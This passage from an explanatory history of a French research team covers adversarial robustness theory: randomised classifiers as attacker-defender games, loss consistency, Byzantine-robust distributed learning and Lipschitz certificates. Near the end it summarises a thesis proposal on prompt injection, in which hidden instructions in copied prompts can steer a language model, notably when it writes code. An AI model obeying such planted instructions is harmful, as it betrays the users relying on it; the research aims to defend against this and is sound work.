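In their example, the inputs lie on a line. Half are deer, all at 0, and half are horses, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move an input by at most 1. One classifier labels an input "horse" only if it is to the left of −½, and the other only if it is to the right of ½. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can move every horse to 0 and every deer to the side labelled "horse".

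Now the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers for each query. The attacker still succeeds with every horse, but any move of a deer fools only one of the classifiers, so the risk falls to ¾. If the attacker always moved deer to the right, the defender could use the left-hand classifier every time and reduce the risk to ½. The attacker can prevent this by tossing a coin too. If the defender has only these two classifiers, neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the two random strategies form a mixed equilibrium.

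Usually the player who moves second has an advantage. The duality gap measures it as the difference between the risk when the defender commits first and the risk when the attacker does. Meunier and colleagues proved that this gap is zero if both may randomise:

inf over μ, max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q, inf over μ of E[loss]

Here μ is a probability distribution over classifiers and Q is a distribution of altered inputs. The infimum is the lowest risk the defender can approach, even if no μ reaches it. The theorem therefore guarantees approximate equilibria, as close to exact as desired. An exact equilibrium exists when the set of classifiers is finite. The theorem requires the loss to be bounded and to satisfy a continuity condition. For two classes, the ordinary error count meets these requirements if the network's scores vary continuously and a tie counts as an error.

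In the 2021 game, a random attack prepared in advance can be just as damaging as one tailored to the classifier. Pinot and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that an attack prepared without seeing the classifier must be weaker. The theorem does not show that the defender's best random strategy beats the best single classifier, and the two could be equally good.

The experiments gave limited support for randomising. On artificial data with ten linear classifiers, the best mixture beat the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of jointly trained networks beat adversarial training by just over one point, without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result was the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues cautioned that it was difficult to draw precise conclusions.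 Their tests used adapted versions of PGD, a kind of attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag later found unreliable for mixtures, so the one-point gain is uncertain.

### Why a low training loss can mislead

The equilibrium theorem applies to the error count itself, but training needs a smooth substitute, or surrogate loss. The usual surrogates are convex, meaning their graphs never bend downwards. In ordinary classification, minimizing such a loss also minimizes the error, a property called consistency. Meunier and colleagues noted in 2021 that others had already proved that no convex loss is a good substitute under attack. Meunier, Pinot, Atif and Chevaleyre returned to the problem with Raphael Ettedgui in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022).

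The failure can occur with a single ambiguous picture, equally likely to be a horse or a deer. A positive score s means "horse" and a negative one "deer", and the loss is the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)) for a horse and log(1 + e^s) for a deer. The lowest possible average loss is log 2, or about 0.693, at a score of 0. If the attacker's budget lets the score vary between −0.01 and 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 0.698, close to the minimum, but the attacker can always produce the wrong answer, so the adversarial risk is 1. Narrowing this range around 0 brings the loss ever closer to its minimum, but the risk stays at 1. A constant score of 1 has a higher loss, about 0.813, but an adversarial risk of only ½.

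Every convex loss has this problem, because the average of the losses at s and −s is never lower than the loss at 0. A non-convex loss can avoid it, for example by being 1 for any score on the wrong side of zero and falling to 0 only when the score is well into the correct side. A score near zero then has a loss of about 1, while a confident answer has an average loss of ½.

The logistic loss also works in this example if one label is clearly more likely. If the picture is a horse 90% of the time, the best score is about 2.2, and scores near zero are far from optimal. But an attacker can create new ties by moving horses and deer to the same place. MILES was still studying how to design losses that are consistent under attack in 2026. *Research activities in Integrity* (Audigier, Bas and colleagues, 2026), a report on the multimedia security project COMPROMIS, lists a thesis in the team on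 this topic.

### When randomness helps

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag followed their re-test by asking when mixtures are useful at all. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi, Meunier, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre answered with a formula in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023).

Adversarial risk of the mixture = average adversarial risk of its members − E[gap]

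For each input, the gap is the share of members the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share the attacker could fool together with a single change. In the three-input example, the gap is ½ for each deer and 0 for each horse, so its average is ¼, and the risk falls from 1 to ¾. A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the members' average risk minus the best member's risk. In another of their examples, no linear classifier has a risk below ⅓, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of ¼.

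With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as the randomised one, though it may lie outside the original set. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "horse". For any threshold t, a deterministic classifier can answer "horse" whenever p(x) is above t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the randomised classifier's adversarial risk is at least the average risk of these deterministic classifiers over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At least one of them has a risk no higher than that average.

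In the three-input example, p is ½ near each end and 0 in the middle. Thresholds below ½ give a classifier with a risk of 1. Higher thresholds give a classifier that always answers "deer", with a risk of ½. The average risk is ¾, the same as the mixture's, so always answering "deer" is better than the mixture. Randomness helped Meunier's defender only because both available classifiers were poor.

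The threshold classifier is a weighted vote for a mixture and a form of randomised smoothing for a network with noisy inputs. In two-class problems, smoothing with the right threshold is therefore at least as robust as a single noisy run. Both the vote and smoothing usually need more computation for each picture.

Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog had found another advantage of the game without a penalty on the attacker. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), they proved that approximate pure equilibria exist for two classes, even in cases where they could not guarantee an exact one. They attributed the contrast with Pinot's theorem to the penalty. However, they described the penalty as replacing the attacker's budget, whereas Pinot and colleagues had kept both.

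The threshold argument also fails when attacks carry a penalty. Suppose that an attack on some input raises the chance of error from 0 to 20% and carries a penalty of 0.3. The attack isn't worth making against the randomised classifier. But it is certain to succeed against 20% of the threshold classifiers, and the attacker gains 0.7 after the penalty in each of those cases, or 0.14 on average over all thresholds. The randomised classifier does better than the average threshold classifier, the reverse of the result without a penalty.

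With more than two classes, a randomised classifier can do better than any deterministic one, even when the attacker faces no penalty for moving inputs and the choice of classifier is unrestricted. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues show this in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) with five equally likely inputs, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a common point, but not inputs farther apart. At each common point, a deterministic classifier can be right about only one of the two neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can give each neighbour's label half the time, which lowers the risk to 1/2. This ring can't occur with two classes, because the labels would have to alternate around an odd number of inputs,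 which is impossible.

For data with finitely many inputs, they proved that randomness can help only if the conflicts between inputs contain at least one of three patterns. The first is a ring of more than three inputs in which each input conflicts only with its two neighbours. The second is a ring in which each input conflicts with all the others except its neighbours. The third is a group in which the attacker can move any two inputs to a common point, but not the whole group. Having one of these patterns doesn't guarantee a benefit. In some constructed cases the benefit approaches ½, but it is unclear how often real photographs contain suitable patterns.

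The results are compatible because they concern different games:

| Result | Classes | Price for attacking | Classifiers allowed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues, 2020 | Two | Yes | Those with continuous scores | No exact pure equilibrium; a mixture can improve on any one classifier |
| Meunier and colleagues, 2021 | Two or more | No | Random choices from a given set | Approximate mixed equilibria exist |
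| *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* | Two | No | Essentially any | Approximate pure equilibria exist |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | Two | No | Any, including threshold versions | A deterministic classifier is at least as good |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2025 | More than two | No | Any, on finitely many inputs | Randomness can help |

The benefit is still hard to measure in practice. Audigier and colleagues report that standard tests overestimate the robustness of randomised networks. MILES, which leads the COMPROMIS work on adversarial examples, developed a new test that found weaknesses missed by both PGD-based tests and Dbouk and Shanbhag's test. Even the lower accuracies in the 2022 re-test may therefore be too high. The problem extends beyond mixtures of a few networks, because any randomised classifier, including one that adds noise, is equivalent to a mixture of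 possibly infinitely many classifiers.

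## Later careers and the spread of the ideas, 2021 to 2026

### Pinot and training with false reports

Rafael Pinot moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2021, and to Sorbonne Université in Paris in 2023. In *Teaching*, he lists two master's courses at Sorbonne since then, including one on privacy and algorithmic fairness.

His main subject since the move has been distributed learning, in which many machines train one model together. Each machine, perhaps a hospital's computer or a phone, computes an update from its own data and sends it to a central server. The server averages the updates, changes the model and sends the new version back. Some machines may send false updates because they are faulty or an attacker controls them. Computer scientists call such machines Byzantine, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who cannot trust each other's messages.

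If five machines report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for one number in the update, the mean is 20.8, so the single false report makes the step about twenty times too large. The median is 1.0. As long as fewer than half of the reports are false, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest reports, whatever the false ones are.

The median works less well when honest machines hold different data. If the honest reports are 0, 0, 4 and 4, their mean is 2, but adding a false report of 100 makes the median 4. *Fixing by Mixing*, a 2023 paper that Pinot wrote with colleagues at EPFL, replaces each report with the average of the reports nearest to it, itself included, before taking the median. If at most one of the five reports is false, the server averages the nearest four. Each honest report then becomes 2, the false one becomes 27, and the median is 2, the same as the honest mean.

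No rule can repair every disagreement of this kind. Among the papers that Pinot lists is *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), with Youssef Allouah, Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta and Geovani Rizk, which gives a limit. Let gᵢ be the gradient on honest machine i's data and ḡ the average over the honest machines. The paper assumes that, whatever the model's current weights,

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

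G allows for disagreement that remains even at the best weights, and B for disagreement that grows with the average gradient. By the theorem, no method can guarantee any finite limit on the error if the share of false machines reaches 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is one half when B = 0, as for the median, and one fifth when B² = 3.

An example with five machines shows why. Three hold data unrelated to the number being learned, so their gradients are always zero. The fourth machine's reports point to the value z and the fifth's to −z, and one of these two machines is sending false reports. The three machines with zero gradients, together with either of the others, satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B² = 3. The correct answer is z if the fifth machine's reports are false and −z if the fourth's are, but the server receives the same reports in both cases. Any answer is therefore wrong by at least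 z in one case, and z can be arbitrarily large. Below the threshold, the paper gives a lower bound on the error of any method and a robust form of gradient descent whose error matches that bound up to a constant factor.

Pinot's work on distributed learning has the same aim as the Dauphine theory, a guarantee that holds for the worst attacker. Rizk co-wrote two of Pinot's papers on the subject, as well as the 2020 paper on mixtures. In distributed learning, the attacker corrupts training instead of the input to a finished classifier, so a model that withstands false updates can still misclassify an altered image.

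In the 2019 theory, random noise protected a classifier through the same mathematics that protects personal data, but in distributed learning, noise that protects the data also helps the attacker. If honest machines whose true reports are near 1 each add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, a false report of 15 no longer stands out. Pinot and his co-authors examined this conflict in a 2021 paper on whether differential privacy and Byzantine resilience "add up", and in 2023 they described a three-way tension between privacy, robustness and accuracy.

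Encryption hides each update from the server without adding noise, though it does not by itself stop the finished model from revealing something about the training data. In 2024, Pinot worked with Renaud Sirdey and Martin Zuber on combining encrypted updates. The three had written a 2021 paper about private deep learning with Cédric Gouy-Pailler. Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot wrote a book, *Robust Machine Learning*, which Springer published in 2024.

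### Araujo and Meunier

Alexandre Araujo had a long collaboration with Siddharth Garg and Farshad Khorrami of New York University from 2023 onwards, according to ML Anthology's *Araujo, Alexandre*. A second bibliography, *Alexandre Araujo*, runs to 2025. Neither lists his employers, so his present post and any others he has held since his thesis are unclear from these sources.

One result of the collaboration was LipSim, a certified measure of image similarity that Sara Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues published in 2024. Similarity measures compare images using features that a neural network extracts, because pixel-by-pixel comparison often disagrees with people's judgement. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly so that the measure matches it with the wrong image.

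LipSim uses a network f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Suppose that the task is to decide which of two reference pictures, x₀ or x₁, is more like a picture x, and that a larger inner product between feature vectors means greater similarity. The lead of x₀ over x₁ is then

M = ⟨f(x), f(x₀) − f(x₁)⟩

Changing x by an ℓ2 length of ε moves f(x) by at most ε, so it changes the lead by at most ε · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖. The decision is safe from every attack shorter than

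r = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

If the lead is 0.1 and the two reference vectors are 0.4 apart, no change to x shorter than 0.25 can reverse the choice. This applies the margin argument for certified classifiers to a comparison. The certificate assumes that the attacker changes only x, not the references. It guarantees only that the choice stays the same, so it can certify a choice that people would reject.

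Araujo has also worked on certificates for medical image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scan, and has co-written research on testing the safety of language models.

The bibliography *Laurent Meunier* lists Meunier's thesis and several papers from 2022, including a large comparison of optimisation methods, and ends with a conference paper from 2023. It gives no employer after the thesis. Its count of 26 papers is unreliable, because the list starts in 2003 and probably includes a namesake's work.

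### Atif and national research policy

Jamal Atif moved increasingly into research management. He became a vice-president of Université Paris Dauphine-PSL in 2020, according to IP Paris' *Jamal Atif appointed Vice-President of Research and Innovation* (2025). According to the same notice, he helped design and carry out France's national AI strategies between 2016 and 2023. He took part in projects including Jean Zay, a public supercomputer for AI research.

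Atif's largest project in research policy was PEPR IA, the state's priority research programme on AI, with a budget of €73 million. The government chose the CEA, the national research centre CNRS and the computing institute Inria to set it up. *PEPR IA*, an account by LISN, a computer science laboratory near Paris, names François Terrier as organiser for the CEA, Atif for the CNRS and Marc Schoenauer for Inria.

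The three consulted French AI researchers and received 252 responses. They worked with five outside experts to reduce these to nine subjects, and a consortium of research teams wrote a proposal for each. Independent reviewers and the national research agency then approved the projects, which involve more than 50 teams, with plans to hire over 150 doctoral students. LISN dates the government's letter to December 2022 but the first submission to March 2022, so at least one of the dates is wrong. A letter date of December 2021 would better fit the two-month deadline it set.

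The government asked the programme to work on trusted AI, which it defined in terms of robustness, fairness, transparency and security, and on AI that needs less energy and data. The programme officially launched on 25 March 2024 and planned a review of its first nine projects for June 2026 (PEPR IA, 2026). Massih-Reza Amini now directs it for the CNRS, according to CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*.

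In September 2025, Atif became vice-president for research and innovation at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, which groups École Polytechnique with five other engineering schools. He still held the post in July 2026, when IP Paris' *Appointment of Jacques Pinget* (2026) listed the executive team. A booklet that CNRS (2026) published in March also describes him as a member of his old laboratory, LAMSADE.

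His public remarks on taking office are about how to run research. In IP Paris (2025), he says his goal is "to create the right conditions for our researchers" to do leading science and develop innovations that serve society, and the longer notice quotes him in similar terms. He does not mention robust or trustworthy AI in either statement, and the government supplied the programme's definition of trusted AI. In February 2025 he was due to speak at the École normale supérieure about public and private AI research. ENS-PSL's *Jamal Atif* gives the session's title but none of his remarks.

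### MILES under new leadership

The notice of Atif's appointment also calls him head of MILES, but a job advertisement from the same year (Université Paris-Dauphine – PSL, 2025) names Alexandre Allauzen and Benjamin Negrevergne as the people in charge. The advertisement is probably more reliable, since it listed the contacts for applicants, and Negrevergne also describes himself as co-leader. The advertisement lists Chevaleyre as a head of the laboratory's wider data science group.

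Negrevergne works on adversarial examples, the security of language models and code generation. In the COMPROMIS project, the team developed LCA, a new test for mixtures of classifiers. Earlier attacks might find a change that fools two of five classifiers and stop there, even though another change would fool the same two and a third. Audigier and colleagues report that LCA looks for larger groups of classifiers that a single change can fool.

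The project also studies attackers who can query a network but cannot see inside it. Such an attacker can make a small change to a picture, keep it if it helps, and try another direction if it doesn't. The search is shorter if the useful changes lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole picture. Bastien Cavarretta, a doctoral student on the project, compared picking directions in the full space and projecting them onto such a surface with picking them within the surface itself. The second method was much more efficient when the surface had far fewer dimensions than the full space. This is a result about optimisation, and the team has not yet turned it into an attack. MILES is also building a platform that runs robustness tests automatically, so that researchers can compare defences under the same conditions.

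Pinot still works with his former colleagues. He and Gouy-Pailler organised a one-day workshop at Sorbonne in September 2025, with Negrevergne as a keynote speaker. In his abstract in *Adversarial Threats on Real Life Learning Systems* (Workshop on Machine Learning Security, 2025), Negrevergne argues that the field has moved on from imperceptible changes to pixels, and that attackers now target the safety training of language models and the prompts people give them.

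In a 2026 doctoral thesis proposal, *From adversarial examples to LLM jailbreaks*, Negrevergne, Pinot and Allauzen want to apply the game between attacker and defender to prompt injection, the hiding of malicious instructions in text that a language model will process. People often copy prompts from one another, and a copied prompt could contain instructions its new user doesn't notice. The danger is greater when the model writes code, because a compiler processes the code without checking whether it is harmful.

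Some of the mathematics should transfer easily. If prompts have a maximum length, the attacker has finitely many to choose from. If the defender also chooses from a finite list of models, classical game theory guarantees a mixed equilibrium. The practical difficulties are greater. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing a pixel by a tiny amount, but words are discrete. There is also no agreed equivalent of the ℓ∞ budget to separate a harmless-looking change to a prompt from an obvious one. The supervisors acknowledge both problems, and add that the observer checking for manipulation is not always human.

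The proposal overstates the team's record by crediting LAMSADE with game-theoretic methods that train certifiably robust models. Boosted Adversarial Training, the best-known of the team's game-based methods, had no certificate and lost its measured advantage in the 2022 re-test. The team's certificates came from its work on noise and Lipschitz constants. Anyone who takes up the thesis will therefore have to derive a guarantee from the game-theoretic approach and adapt that approach to text.

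The Lipschitz work has continued elsewhere. According to his *CV*, Delattre has been a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute of Science Tokyo since 2025, where he works on certified robustness. He announced in May 2026 that the machine learning conference ICML had accepted his paper on certificates for combined text and images.

### Courses, theorems and products

The early papers are now used in teaching at Dauphine. In June 2025, Vérine and Delattre presented adversarial training, Lipschitz networks and randomised networks as defences in a practical course. Students attacked a linear model and then a neural network, trained a robust classifier, and could then experiment with smoothing or Lipschitz networks. The slides cite Pinot's 2019 and 2020 papers and Cohen's work on smoothing, but not Dbouk and Shanbhag's re-test. They also describe all randomised defences as an average over noisy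 inputs, which fits smoothing but not Pinot's 2019 classifier.

Pinot taught a course on trustworthy machine learning to executives at Dauphine in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 he spoke on trustworthy machine learning through randomisation at a summer school run by the bank BNP Paribas. The ideas therefore reached an audience connected with industry, but the talk is not evidence that the bank used them.

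Researchers outside the team have built on its theorems. The 2021 equilibrium theorem shows that good random strategies exist, but not how to find them for neural networks. Meunier and colleagues had algorithms with guarantees for a finite list of classifiers, but only heuristics when a network's weights could take any value. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed an algorithm for this harder case, called Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*.

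FRAT keeps several networks and a weight for each. In every round, the attacker chooses a random change to each picture, favouring changes that cause a high loss. The probability density of a change is proportional to e^(loss/β), so with β = 0.5 a change with a loss of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a loss of 1. The algorithm approximates this choice by running PGD with some Gaussian noise at each step. Each network then learns from the altered pictures, and its weight wⱼ changes according to its loss ℓⱼ:

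new wⱼ = wⱼ · e^(−η′ℓⱼ) / Σₖ wₖ · e^(−η′ℓₖ)

The step size η′ controls how quickly the weights change. If two networks start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 2, a step size of 1 gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the network that does worse under attack answers fewer queries.

Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this process approaches a mixed equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after time T. The idealised version runs in continuous time and allows any distribution over networks. A practical program uses a fixed number of networks and runs in discrete steps, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover it.

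The 2021 theorem proves only that an equilibrium exists, but they also credit Meunier and colleagues with showing that randomised classifiers outperform deterministic ones even against a randomised attacker. Even with two classes, where an unrestricted defender does not need randomness, FRAT can still be useful if the defender must choose from a limited family of networks, as is usual in practice.

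It is much harder to establish whether deployed systems use the team's methods. COMPROMIS aims to serve security agencies, industry and producers of multimedia content, and the consulting firm Wavestone paid for Araujo's thesis. Neither fact shows that anyone adopted a defence, and there is no documented case of a commercial product or public service running one of the team's methods. Companies rarely publish how they protect their models, so undisclosed use is possible. However, using the certified networks for ordinary image classification would mean accepting far more errors on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifiers make.
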